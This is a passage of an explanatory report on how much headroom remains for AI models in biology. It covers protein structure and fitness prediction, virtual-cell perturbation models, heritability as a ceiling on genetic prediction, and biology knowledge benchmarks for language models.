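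Databases hold billions of protein sequences because sequencing is cheap. Structures and fitness measurements are much scarcer because they take more laboratory work. AI ended a long plateau in structure prediction, but fitness prediction then seemed to plateau as models grew larger.

### Predicting structures

Every two years since 1994, teams in a competition called CASP have predicted protein structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. The main score, from 0 to 100, averages the percentages of the protein chain placed within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the true position (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). From 2006 to 2016, the best team's median score on the hardest proteins stalled at about 40. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and its successor AlphaFold2 reached 87 in 2020.

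A curve fitted to the scores in 2016 would probably have levelled off not far above 40. The limit turned out to be the methods, since AlphaFold2 learned from public databases of sequences and structures that other teams could use too.

AlphaFold2 first collects related sequences, mostly from other species, and aligns them. When two positions touch in the folded protein, a mutation at one often goes with a compensating mutation at the other, so positions that change together are probably close in space. *Balancing speed and precision in protein folding* describes how one part of the network refines these clues in 48 successive blocks and another turns them into coordinates. The program makes five predictions and ranks them by its estimate of their accuracy.

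Predictions for a single, stable protein have little room left to improve on the CASP score. Part of the remaining gap is noise in the experimental structures they are scored against, because two crystals of the same protein often give structures that differ by about half an ångström. A perfect predictor would lose some points to this noise, but not many, because the score's thresholds are generous.

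Flexible proteins cause a different problem. Suppose a protein spends 60% of its time in one shape and 40% in another, and crystals capture the two shapes in the same proportions. If predictions are scored against whichever shape was captured, a program that must name one shape can't be right more than 60% of the time. Some stretches of protein have no settled shape, so scoring a prediction against a single structure makes little sense there. A fairer test would score predictions of the range of shapes and how common each one is.

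#### Complexes

Predicting how proteins fit together has much more headroom. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, predicts the structures of proteins bound to other proteins, DNA, RNA and small molecules, although *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* notes that it works only with predefined libraries of small molecules. Antibodies are especially hard. Latent Space's *ESM* explains that they mutate very fast to keep up with new pathogens, so they lack the record of related sequences that AlphaFold relies on.

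A newer system, ESMFold2, can predict a protein's structure without lining up related sequences. Biohub, a non-profit research organisation, released it in May 2026. It combines ESMC, a language model that Biohub trained on protein sequences, with a network that uses ESMC's output to produce the structure. It still depends partly on the older approach, because its training data included structures that AlphaFold2 had predicted.

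Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian* gives results from the preprint on FoldBench, a benchmark that includes complexes. The score is the share of predicted complexes that pass a quality threshold:

| System | Antibody with its target |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3, with related sequences | 47% |
| ESMFold2, sequence alone | 50% |
| ESMFold2, with related sequences | 53% |

The first two figures each have a margin of error of about two points, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance. The lead is more convincing when both systems have related sequences. On complexes of other proteins, ESMFold2 passes 76% of the time.

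Both 50% and 53% are well below the ceiling. When the researchers drew 1,000 predictions for each antibody complex and kept the one the model rated highest, the pass rate rose from 49% to 65%. More computing at the time of use was enough for the same model, given the same information, to produce many correct answers that it had missed on a single try.

#### Designed binders

Biohub also used ESMFold2 in reverse, searching for sequences that the model predicted would bind to a target protein. The researchers then made some of the designs and tested them in the laboratory. This kind of test doesn't require a known answer for comparison, because researchers can measure directly whether a design binds.

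The targets were five proteins important in cancer and immunology. Biohub (2026) reports hit rates (the share of tested designs that bound) of 36 to 88% for small compact proteins and 15 to 29% for antibody-based designs. For one target, PD-L1, the designs also restored signalling in immune cells. According to Neurohive, one predicted structure matched the crystal structure to within about 1.2 ångströms.

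These percentages could still rise to 100%, but the increase may not matter much. At a hit rate of 15%, a laboratory that tests 20 independent designs has a 96% chance of finding at least one binder. A better measure of progress would be how many difficult targets yield any binder, and five prominent targets aren't enough to measure that. Binding a target is also not enough to make a molecule a drug.

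### The scaling wall in fitness prediction

Protein language models learn from amino acid sequences much as text models learn from writing. They are trained either to fill in hidden amino acids or to predict each amino acid from the ones before it. Evolution tends to remove harmful mutations, so a model that has learned which sequences occur in nature should also be able to predict, to some extent, which mutations are harmful.

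ProteinGym, a benchmark from 2023, tests this with more than 200 sets of measurements. Most come from deep mutational scanning, in which a laboratory makes thousands of mutants of one protein and measures how well each works. The score is the Spearman correlation between the model's ranking of the mutants and the laboratory's. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. The test is usually zero-shot, meaning the model was not trained on any fitness measurements.

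In 2025 Pascal Notin, first author of the ProteinGym paper, asked in an essay whether protein language models had hit a scaling wall. In several families of models, the score levelled off at around one billion parameters and fell beyond about five billion. Models that combined related sequences with structures did better, even some very simple ones. Models trained on DNA, which in principle carries extra information, ranked near the bottom. The pattern has held as new models have joined the leaderboard. One of the leaders, ProSST, uses structures and does best at about 110 million parameters.

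More compute has done little to raise this score. Eris (2026), in *No Generation without Representation*, trained a 309-million-parameter model in 40 hours of processor time. Its correlation of 0.39 is competitive with those of models that used 50 to 200 times as much compute.

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) investigated why protein language models appear to hit a ceiling as they get larger, in *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, published in Nature Computational Science. They compared existing models on 154 ProteinGym experiments, covering about 487,000 single mutations. The main family was ESM2, which comes in six sizes from 8 million to 15 billion parameters. The model with 650 million parameters did better than those with 3 billion and 15 billion. Other families behaved similarly. In ProGen3, for example, the versions with 1 and 3 billion parameters beat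 those with 10 and 46 billion.

The larger models were still better at the task they had trained for, which was predicting amino acids.

### How a better sequence model can rank mutations worse

The explanation lies in how researchers turn a language model into a fitness predictor:

1. At each position, the model gives a probability to every one of the 20 amino acids, and these add up to 1.
2. The score of a mutation is ln(probability of the new amino acid) − ln(probability of the original). A score near zero predicts a harmless mutation, and a strongly negative one predicts damage.
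3. Training rewards the model for giving more probability to the amino acid that is actually there. Larger models do this better.
4. If the original amino acid gets nearly all the probability at every position, the other 19 share almost nothing. Every mutation then gets a strongly negative score, whether or not the position matters.

Here is an invented example with two positions. Mutations are harmful at the one buried in the protein's core and harmless at the one on the surface. At each position, the other 19 amino acids share the remaining probability equally.

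| Model | Original, core | Original, surface | Average loss | Score, core mutation | Score, surface mutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6% | 7% | 2.74 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Medium | 70% | 13% | 1.20 | −3.8 | −1.0 |
| Large | 99% | 99.5% | 0.01 | −7.5 | −8.2 |

The large model has by far the lowest loss, but it ranks the harmless mutation as the worse one. The difference between 99% and 99.5% hardly affects the loss, so training does little to correct errors that small. The small model also gets the order wrong, because it has learned almost nothing about either position. Only the medium model ranks the two mutations correctly.

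A model that has memorized a protein's sequence can fill in any missing amino acid, but that doesn't show which amino acids could change without harming the protein's function. Comparing related sequences from other species would help more. A position that is the same in all of them probably matters, and one that varies probably doesn't.

#### PTEN and the bell curve

Hou and colleagues show the effect in PTEN, a protein that suppresses tumours. Two laboratory experiments had measured its mutants, one by cell growth and the other by protein stability. In both, about 20% of mutations were harmful and most of the others did little. The smallest ESM2 model gave nearly all mutations scores close to zero, while the largest gave nearly every original amino acid a probability close to 1 and so predicted that most mutations were harmful.

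The version with 150 million parameters matched the real pattern best, with correlations of 0.55 for growth and 0.46 for stability. The smallest and largest models both scored below 0.3 on each experiment.

Across all 154 experiments, accuracy was highest when the model gave the original amino acids a typical probability of about 30% (an average loss of 1.2), and it fell at higher and lower probabilities. ESM2 models of every size did about equally well on proteins in that middle range. The 650-million-parameter model has the best average because more proteins fall in that range for that model. The best size therefore differs from protein to protein, and for PTEN it was smaller than 650 million parameters.

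Hou and colleagues also split the task into predicting which positions are sensitive to mutation and predicting which replacements a given position tolerates. Only performance on the first part followed the bell curve. On the second, models did better the more probability they gave to the original amino acid, but no model in ProteinGym averaged above 0.3. Most of the models' success comes from finding the sensitive positions, so when they fail at that, the overall score falls.

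The probability a model assigns to a protein depends partly on factors unrelated to fitness. Proteins with many relatives in the training data tend to get higher probabilities. Random choices made during training also have an effect. Hou and colleagues compared five models that differed only in those choices. For about 10% of proteins, the average loss differed by more than 0.5 between models. For one mouse protein, it was 1.1 in one model and 2.3 in another.

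Two further results support the explanation. Models trained separately on the relatives of each protein showed no bell curve, as we would expect if the problem comes from no longer capturing what the relatives have in common. Larger models keep improving on viral proteins. These are rare in the training data, so even large models give them fairly low probabilities and haven't yet passed the peak.

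The evidence still comes mostly from comparing finished models, which differ in more than one way. It also isn't clear why a model is so certain about particular proteins. It may have memorised them, although Hou and colleagues found that having too many relatives in the training data did not cause the drop. A stronger test would be to train a large model to match the pattern among relatives, as they recommend, and see whether the decline disappears.

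The simplest method in the comparison, a table that counts how often each amino acid appears at each position among a protein's relatives, scores about 0.36 on these experiments. That is most of the score that models with billions of parameters achieve.

### More sequences and a different score

ESMC, the language model behind ESMFold2, seems at first to contradict this, because its results kept improving as the models grew, while ESM2's had flattened. *ESM Cambrian*, the announcement from EvolutionaryScale, which developed ESMC and later joined Biohub, describes versions with 300 million, 600 million and 6 billion parameters. The smallest matches ESM2 at 650 million parameters, the middle one rivals ESM2 at 3 billion, and the largest beats every ESM2 model by a wide margin.

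This score, though, measures how well the model captures protein structure, not fitness. For a protein with L amino acids, the researchers take the L pairs of positions that the model ranks as most likely to be in contact and count how many really are. According to Yoo's slides on the preprint *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*, a simple statistical model reads these pairs from the network's internal activity after training on only 20 proteins. So this score depends on what the network represents internally, while the usual fitness score depends only on its output probabilities.

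Yoo attributes ESM2's plateau to its training data, about 50 million sequences. ESMC trained on 2.8 billion, including many from microbes in soil, oceans and animal guts. If that explanation is right, the plateau was a bottleneck that more data removed. The explanation is plausible, but the developers also changed the model's design and training, so comparing the two models doesn't isolate the effect of the data. Training the same design on both datasets would show whether the data made the difference.

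EvolutionaryScale says that returns are not diminishing up to 6 billion parameters and that further scaling should help. The trend is a straight line only when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale. Each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points, so each extra point takes more compute than the last. The line must eventually flatten, because no more than 100% of the predicted contacts can be right. The trend is also older than the 2026 release, since Biohub's Salvatore Candido says in Benchling's *Behind the Model* that the team built ESMC about a year and a half earlier.

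None of this shows that ESMC has passed the plateau in fitness prediction. On ProteinGym, the 600-million-parameter version does about as well as the 300-million-parameter one, and Hou and colleagues found the same bell curve in ESMC as in other models. The extra sequences came with no visible gain in fitness prediction, despite a clear gain on the other score.

#### Does more sequence data help with fitness?

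Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson (2025), in *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models*, tested the effect of data more directly, using 14 models with the same design, each trained on the sequences available in a different year from 2011 to 2024. The average correlation on ProteinGym fluctuated and peaked at 0.38. It fell between 2018 and 2021 even though the database grew by about a billion sequences.

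Spinner and colleagues conclude that the models have not reached data saturation, because the results still depend on which sequences the models are trained on. That doesn't quite follow, since some of the variation between years may be noise around a plateau. Each year's model was trained only once, and Hou and colleagues' five models show how much results can change from random choices alone.

The case for more data is stronger for proteins with many known relatives. On four experiments with beta-lactamase, an enzyme that protects bacteria from penicillin, the correlation rose from about 0.25 with the oldest data to more than 0.6 with the newest. But laboratory measurements from just one of the experiments helped about as much as a decade of collecting sequences. A model with those measurements could predict the other experiments with a correlation of about 0.6, whichever year's language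 model it used.

In some areas, even sequences are scarce. An antibody has two kinds of chain, and most sequencing doesn't record which ones belong together. In *Data-optimal scaling of paired antibody language models*, Ndung'u, Ward and Briney trained 15 models on different amounts of paired data and estimated that an antibody model equivalent to the 650-million-parameter ESM2 would need about 5.5 million pairs. An estimate like this makes a shortage easy to recognise as a bottleneck, because a laboratory can work out what it would cost to fix.

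### Adding laboratory measurements

ProGen3, from the company Profluent, provides the best evidence that the larger models had learned something useful that the zero-shot score did not measure. *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins* describes the models, the largest of which has 46 billion parameters and trained on 1.5 trillion amino acids. The medium-sized versions predicted fitness best without laboratory data, but the larger versions tended to do better after further training on fitness measurements.

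After a little extra training on measured data, the same networks ranked differently, with the large ones ahead of the medium ones. This suggests that the large networks already contained more information about fitness, though larger networks can also be better at learning from new examples, which may explain some of the gain. Neurohive reports a similar result for ESMC, in which a simple linear model using 108 of the network's internal features predicted how mutations affect the enzyme Src, with a correlation of 0.74.

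Profluent's *Introducing ProGen3* reports that larger models also generated a wider variety of proteins, a benefit ProteinGym doesn't measure. Someone looking for an enzyme unlike any in nature might prefer the 46-billion-parameter model even if it ranks single mutations slightly worse.

Even a small model predicts the effects of mutations better when it is combined with measurements from the same protein. Spinner and colleagues fitted a simple regression to the output of their language models. Measurements for 10% of a protein's mutants raised the average correlation on the rest from 0.38 to 0.52, and measurements for 80% raised it to about 0.675.

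Part of that gain arises because the test is easy. If the training data include several mutations at position 50, the regression can learn that position 50 is sensitive and apply this to other mutations there. When Spinner and colleagues tested on stretches of the protein with no measurements, the score of a regression that didn't use a language model fell to almost zero. More measurements still improved predictions in that harder test, but newer language models didn't consistently do better than older ones.

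### How much headroom is left in fitness prediction

If repeats of a typical ProteinGym experiment correlate at 0.8, the noise ceiling is the square root of 0.8, about 0.89, and a model scoring 0.39 has 0.50 of headroom. If the repeats correlate at 0.5, the ceiling is about 0.71 and the headroom is 0.32. The repeat correlation varies between experiments, so a proper estimate would require calculating a ceiling for each one and averaging them.

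Spinner and colleagues' regression gives a rough lower bound on the average noise ceiling without repeat measurements. It scores 0.675, so the ceiling is probably at least that high. Considering only the noise ceiling, that leaves a sequence-only model at 0.39 with between 0.29 and 0.61 of headroom. Models that also use structures and related sequences score higher, so they have less headroom.

But the regression used measurements from the same experiment. A zero-shot model doesn't have that information, so its ceiling is different. Carlin's *The problem with ProteinGym* points out that the benchmark averages nearly unrelated tasks. Some experiments measure growth, others stability or how tightly a protein binds a particular molecule, and a model that reads only the sequence gets no information about which was measured. Carlin also found that larger models do better on some experiments and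 not on others, which doesn't show in the average.

We can calculate how much this missing information lowers the ceiling in a simple case. Suppose two experiments measure different properties of the same protein, and their true results correlate at c. A model that has to give the same ranking for both can't have an average correlation with them above √((1 + c) / 2). With c = 0.5, that is 0.87, even if the measurements are perfect. If repeats of each experiment correlate at 0.8, the ceiling drops to 0.87 × 0.89, or about 0.77. Telling the model what each experiment measured would raise it to 0.89.

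So the plateau in fitness prediction came mainly from the score and from missing data. The usual way of scoring mutations penalises models for becoming too certain about natural sequences, and a single average across experiments hides the ones on which models improve. The most useful missing data are laboratory measurements, though structures and related sequences help too. Chance probably matters much less, since a typical experiment averages over many copies of each mutant. The pace of experiments also matters less than in most of biology, because deep mutational scanning tests thousands of mutants at once. But it works only for properties that a laboratory can measure in bulk, and many of the effects that matter in a patient can't be measured that way.

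## Cells and inherited disease risk: missing data and a measured limit

Almost every cell in the body has the same DNA, and a nerve cell differs from a liver cell mainly in which genes are active. Cells copy active genes into RNA, so biologists measure activity by counting RNA molecules. They can also turn one gene down with a tool called CRISPR interference and count again to see how the other genes respond. A program that reliably predicted these responses, often called a virtual cell, would let biologists screen thousands of possible drug targets without running an experiment for each.

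Nobody has established how accurate such a program could be. But geneticists can calculate the limit on how accurately a person's DNA can predict their height or their risk of a disease.

### Large models against simple sums

Several research groups have built foundation models of cells, which are large networks, trained on broad data, that others can adapt to many tasks. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, Nature Methods, 2025) compared five of these models and two other deep-learning models with much simpler methods.

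The first test used leukaemia cells in which a laboratory had increased the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other 62 pairs. The simple method added the two genes' separate effects. If gene A raises the activity of a third gene by 1 unit on a logarithmic scale and gene B raises it by 0.5, the method predicts that both together will raise it by 1.5. Every model had a substantially larger error than the simple method.

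Adding two genes' separate effects can't reveal interactions, in which the genes' combined effect differs from that sum. The researchers found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and an affected gene. A baseline that always predicts no change implies an interaction wherever the sum is far from zero, and none of the models identified the real interactions better than that baseline. For most genes, three of the models made the same prediction whichever pair the laboratory had made more active.

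The second test was to predict the effects of turning down genes that were missing from the training data. The simplest baseline predicted the average response to turning down all the other genes, and no deep-learning model consistently beat it. A simple linear model did, after training on the same kind of experiment in another type of cell. Pretraining on large collections of undisturbed cells helped only slightly. The kind of data therefore seems to have mattered more than the kind of model.

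The study covered only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines (cells that laboratories keep growing indefinitely), and didn't exclude experiments in which the tool may have failed to change its target gene. But Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, also report that a simple baseline outperforms the best deep-learning models. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports a similar result on four datasets for a related task, predicting how a new group of cells responds to a known stimulus.

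### Faulty scores and weak signals

One reply is that the scores favour models that predict little change. Suppose turning down a gene changes the activity of 30 of 1,000 measured genes by 1 unit each. Predicting no change gives a total squared error of 30. A model that gets all 30 exactly right but is off by 0.2 on each of the other 970 has a total of about 39, so it scores worse, although a biologist would find it far more useful.

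Averages can also score well by capturing effects that most genes share. If turning down almost any gene slows a cell's growth, a program that always predicts the signs of slow growth will look accurate without having learned anything about particular genes. *Systema*, which presents a framework for separating such shared effects from specific ones, reports that simple averages performed about as well as established models across ten datasets. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, cites newer benchmarks with scores on which foundation models do better, and concludes that "the jury is still out". Faulty scores probably don't explain the whole result, though, because Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues got the same overall picture with other scores, including ones restricted to the genes that changed most.

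The first Virtual Cell Challenge showed how much a score can distort results. The non-profit Arc Institute launched this annual competition in 2025, and teams predicted the effects of turning down genes in human embryonic stem cells. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* describes three scores: whether each predicted response was closer to the right experiment than to the others, how well the model identified the affected genes, and the average error across all genes. Almost every model had a larger average error than the baseline, but the rules gave no extra penalty for this, so the top teams focused on the other two scores. According to *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge*, the winner's average error was more than 37 times the baseline's. *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (2025) reports that simple changes to the data, such as increasing its spread, could multiply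 a team's score, and that altered random data sometimes beat the top models.

Another reply is that the data contain too little signal. RNA counts are samples, and small samples are noisy. The 2025 challenge had about 1,000 cells for each gene turned down. If a gene averages one counted molecule per cell, the total is about 1,000 molecules, and chance typically shifts it by about 3%, so a 20% drop is easy to see. If the gene averages one molecule per 100 cells, the total is about ten, chance shifts it by about 30%, and a 20% drop can't be told apart from chance. Differences between cells add more noise.

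*The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge* describes an estimate of the noise ceiling made by splitting the real cells into two halves and comparing them. This put the limit on the gene-list score at about 40%. The true ceiling is probably somewhat higher, because fewer of the affected genes can be detected in half the cells than in all of them, and because both halves contain errors, while a perfect predictor would add none.

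Turbine, whose simple regression came 15th, argues in *How did we get a regression model to the top* that models with relevant data can already approach the reproducibility of laboratory results for some effects. For those effects, there may be little left to gain on this kind of test. Turbine adds that the 2025 task was too easy to show that a model would work across different kinds of experiment.

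### The 2026 challenge

Newer models have trained on far more cells that someone has disturbed by altering a gene or adding a drug. The best known is Arc's State, released in June 2025. Nexithon Technologies' *Arc Institute Virtual Cell AI* (2026) gives State's training data as 167 million undisturbed cells and more than 100 million disturbed ones, from 70 cell lines. Arc reports that, in its own evaluation, State beat every published method at predicting how cells respond to such changes. But at the end of the 2025 challenge, Arc still concluded that models did not consistently outperform simple baselines on every metric.

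The second challenge was harder because teams had to predict responses in cell lines for which they had no example responses (Arc Institute, *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge*, 2026). They received only measurements of the undisturbed cells and a list of genes, although they could train on any other data. Arc used three cell lines for the public leaderboard and another three for the final test. It combined six scores to make any single score harder to exploit.

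The results came out in November. According to DeepTech's Chinese report on the competition, *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), the sequencing company Illumina won with a score of 0.44. The next six teams scored between about 0.31 and 0.33. The leading teams all looked up what turning down the same gene had done in other cells, then adjusted the result for the new cell line. They could do this because public data from the leukaemia line K562 already covered 277 of the 300 test genes, and data from two other lines covered 298.

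Foundation models had a supporting role at most. FlowState, a team of two independent researchers, came second without one by cleaning and combining 222 public datasets from 128 studies. The company Xaira came third with a foundation model trained on more than 37 million cells, but it combined the model's predictions with measured responses and corrected them statistically.

According to DeepTech, Arc's analysis found that the models are good at transferring what cells have in common but poor at predicting what is specific to one cell type. When the ten best models on the public leaderboard predicted the effect of the same gene in different cell lines, their predictions had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, while the measured responses had a similarity of only 0.55. The models also predicted too many changes. Turning down a gene typically caused significant changes in 22 to 44 others, but Illumina's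 model predicted about 500. Scores were noticeably lower for a brain-tumour line in which each gene affected a median of 102 others, compared with 25 and 32 in the other two test lines.

David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said at the awards event that current models don't yet add much beyond a real measurement from another cell line. That is a fair summary of the task in late 2026. We can't tell from the two competitions how fast models are improving, because the cells, task and scoring all changed between them.

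### More data or better instruments

Alex Plesa, who has spent ten years building predictive models of how human cells age, thinks the instruments are the bottleneck. Biologists have to break a cell open to count its RNA, so they get thousands of measurements but only once (Plesa, 2026, *AI for Bio Doesn't Need More Data*). They can also attach glowing tags to proteins and watch a living cell through a microscope, but the colours start to blend after three or four tags. No instrument can take many kinds of measurements quickly while keeping the cell alive.

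Plesa's main example of what a better instrument can do is the voltage clamp, which continuously measures and controls a nerve cell's voltage. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used it to work out equations in 1952 that still predict nerve impulses. But they had to control only one quantity, while a cell's state depends on thousands.

The limitation matters most for predicting what one particular cell will do. Suppose a drug switches on a gene after two hours in half the cells and after six hours in the rest. At four hours, averaging across the cells makes the gene look half on, although no cell is in that state. If no measurement of a living cell can distinguish the two kinds, nobody can correctly guess a given cell's state at four hours more than half the time. Counting its RNA beforehand might reveal which kind it is, but would kill it before the gene switched on. Even a billion more such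 measurements would not raise this 50% ceiling, but an instrument that read the right signal without harming the cell would.

The rival view is that biologists should gather much more of the data they already know how to collect. Illumina (2026) credits its win to its Billion Cell Atlas, which records the effects of altering genes in more than 200 cell lines. The linear model in the Nature Methods study also performed best when trained on this kind of data. But the second-placed team used only public data, and Illumina's statistical methods also differed from its rivals'. Training Illumina's system on public data alone would show how much of its lead came from the atlas.

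More data of this kind would probably help with the task in the challenge. Researchers can measure a cell line's average response without following any single cell, by treating some cells, leaving others alone and comparing the groups. More cell lines would give models more examples of how responses differ. But Thomas (2026), in *Risks and Limitations of AI in the Life Sciences*, warns that more data doesn't help when it has systematic biases or leaves out the relevant measurements. In those cases, a model trained on a larger dataset would mostly learn the same errors more precisely. Thomas also argues that many medical problems need new kinds of laboratory test.

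### Heritability as a ceiling

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within a population, that comes from genetic differences. Young (2019), in *Solving the missing heritability problem*, explains how researchers estimate it from twins. Identical twins have the same DNA, while non-identical twins share half of their genetic differences on average. If the two kinds of twins have equally similar upbringings, any extra resemblance between identical twins comes from the other half, so doubling it gives the heritability:

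heritability = 2 × (correlation of identical twins − correlation of non-identical twins)

If identical twins' heights correlate at 0.85 and non-identical twins' at 0.45, heritability is 80%, the usual estimate for height. The estimate is too high if identical twins have more similar environments than non-identical twins do.

*Phenome-wide heritability analysis of the UK Biobank* (Ge, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes heritability as an upper bound on how useful genetic risk prediction can be. If the heritability of height is 80%, the other 20% of the variation comes from things that DNA doesn't record, and no AI can recover it from DNA. Identical twins are effectively repeat measurements of the same DNA. If they resemble each other only because of their genes, the correlation between their heights equals the heritability. By the square-root rule for repeat measurements, the correlation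 between a DNA-based prediction and actual height can then be at most √0.8, or about 0.89.

This ceiling applies only to predictions from DNA, and only in the population in which heritability was estimated. A doctor who also knows a patient's age, weight and blood pressure may predict heart disease better than DNA alone would allow. Heritability can also change. If every child in a country had the same diet, heights would vary less, and genes would account for a larger share of the remaining variation.

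### Height

Geneticists usually predict a trait from DNA by computing a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. They estimate these effects in genome-wide association studies, which search the genome for variants that are more common in, say, taller people.

Early genetic scores predicted height poorly. *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data* reports that the first three studies, with more than 50,000 samples in total, found 54 regions of the genome that explained about 5% of the variation. *Forensic skeletal and molecular anthropology face to face* gives about 10% for a 2010 study of more than 180,000 people. Geneticists called the gap between such figures and the 80% from twin studies "missing heritability". Proposed explanations included variants with effects too small to detect, rare variants that the tests didn't cover, and overestimates from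 the twin studies.

Much of the inherited variation in height comes from variants with small effects. *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues, 2022) combined data from 5.4 million people and found 12,111 variants associated with height. In people of European ancestry, these explained 40% of the variation in height, and a score using all the roughly 1.4 million variants in the study explained 45%. That is close to the predicted limit for common variants, so a larger study or a better model of the same variants would add little.

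About three-quarters of the participants had mainly European ancestry, and prediction was much worse for other groups, at 14 to 24% even with all the variants. The genetic effects were similar across groups, but many of the tested variants are only markers for a nearby variant that affects height, and a marker that works in one population may not work in another. More data from other populations should reduce this bottleneck.

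Even for Europeans, the limit applied only to common variants. *Whole-genome sequencing of 490,640 UK Biobank participants*, from August 2025, describes a large British health study's complete genomes, which include rare variants. Later that year, Pierrick Wainschtein, Loïc Yengo and colleagues used about 350,000 of the genomes to estimate heritability for 34 traits and diseases. On average, the sequenced variants accounted for about 88% of the heritability estimated from relatives, with 68 percentage points from common variants and 20 from rare ones. Much of the heritability that had seemed to be missing was therefore in the DNA, and predictions from complete genomes have a higher ceiling than predictions from common variants alone.

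That higher ceiling will be difficult to reach because a polygenic score needs the effect of each rare variant, while researchers can estimate the variants' total contribution without knowing their individual effects. A variant carried by one person in 10,000 would appear in about 500 people in a study of 5 million. If a disease affects 1% of the population, about five of those carriers would have it even if the variant had no effect. If the variant doubled the risk, about ten would have it, and that difference would be hard to distinguish from chance when researchers are testing millions of variants.

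### From heritability to predicting a disease

Height is easy to handle because it is continuous. For a disease that people either get or don't, geneticists imagine a hidden scale of liability, made up of many small influences, and assume that people above a threshold become ill. Suppose 10% of people develop a disease at some point in their lives, and the heritability of liability is 50%.

1. Liability follows a bell curve, and the 10% with the highest liability become ill.
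2. A perfect DNA predictor knows everyone's genetic liability, but not the other half of the variation. Its correlation with total liability is √0.5, or 0.71.
3. Of 1,000 people, the predictor flags the 100 with the highest genetic liability.
4. The bell curve then implies that about 47 of those 100 become ill. The other 53 are false alarms, and another 53 people become ill without a warning.

Choosing 100 people at random would find ten of the future patients. A polygenic score that captured 10% of the variation in liability would find about 22, and a perfect score would find roughly twice as many as that. On the ROC-AUC scale, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking, the weaker score gets about 0.67 and the ceiling is about 0.87.

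Identical twins provide a check. If they resemble each other only because of their DNA, the same assumptions predict that in 500 pairs:

- both twins become ill in about 16
- one twin becomes ill in about 68
- neither becomes ill in the other 416

A patient's identical twin would therefore have about a 32% chance of becoming ill. If records showed only 20%, the heritability estimate and the ceiling would both be too high. If they showed 45%, either heritability would be higher than 50% or twins would also share environmental causes of the disease.

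The 68 split pairs also set a limit that doesn't depend on the bell curve. A program that uses only inherited DNA must make the same prediction for identical twins, so it will be wrong about one twin in every split pair, which means at least 68 mistakes per 1,000 people. The perfect predictor in the example makes 106 when it has to flag 100 people. If a company claimed that its DNA test made only 20 mistakes per 1,000 for this disease, we could reject the claim without knowing how the test works.

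### What a repeat experiment would show

Researchers studying cells don't have an equally well-established ceiling. The closest equivalent to comparing identical twins would be to turn down the same genes twice in the same cell line. Noise makes measured responses look less alike than they are, so the agreement between the two sets of results would help show how much of the measured difference between cell lines is real.

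Suppose the similarity of 0.55 between cell lines is a correlation, and all the measurements are equally noisy. If repeat measurements in one line correlate at 0.8, a perfect predictor would score 0.89. Using the true response in another line as the prediction would score only 0.61, leaving 0.28 of headroom for models that learn what is specific to each cell type. But if repeats correlate at only 0.55, both would score 0.74. The responses in the two lines would then be the same apart from noise, so the models' failure to predict differences between them would not show a weakness in the models.

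## Biological expertise and laboratory work

Protein and cell models learn from sequences and measurements, while general models such as GPT and Claude learn mostly from text. Biologists use the general models to answer questions, plan experiments and work out why one failed. The headroom of general models is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how good a biologist could possibly be and much of the work is physical lab work that a language model can't do itself.

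### Knowledge and troubleshooting tests

In 2025 Lennart Justen compared 27 models from about three years of development on eight biology benchmarks. The best score rose more than fourfold on the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in laboratory work with viruses. OpenAI's o3 scored about twice as high as expert virologists. According to METR (2026), it outperformed 94% of them on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Three of Justen's eight benchmarks already showed signs of saturation.

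SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has since written harder tests. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download):

| Test | What it covers | Experts | Best open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting | Under 33% | 59% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, second version (text only) | Practical virology | 21% | 56% |
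| World Class Biology | Research problems that need rare expertise | Under 14% | 48% |

The table leaves out the leading closed models. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes OpenAI's latest flagship as highly capable, with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step up in biology. A single release is not enough to establish a plateau.

The models appear to have 41 to 52 percentage points of headroom, but the scoring exaggerates both that figure and their lead over experts. In the first two tests, each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones. On a question with seven statements, someone who judges each one correctly 80% of the time gets the whole question right 21% of the time (0.8^7). Someone who judges each one correctly 90% of the time gets it right 48% of the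 time, so a moderate lead in knowledge can more than double the score.

Mistakes in the answer key compound in the same way. If the key is wrong about 2% of statements, about 13% of seven-statement questions contain at least one mistake, so the noise ceiling is 87%.

World Class Biology requires written answers, which a jury of three AI models marks against an expert's rubric. The three models were versions of three of the 13 being compared. They could easily reject a good answer that the expert hadn't thought of.

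The experts' scores also depend on how much time and help they are allowed. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could consult anything except AI and their colleagues. A specialist who had a week and could ask colleagues for help would probably do much better.

### Agents, robots and the next experiment

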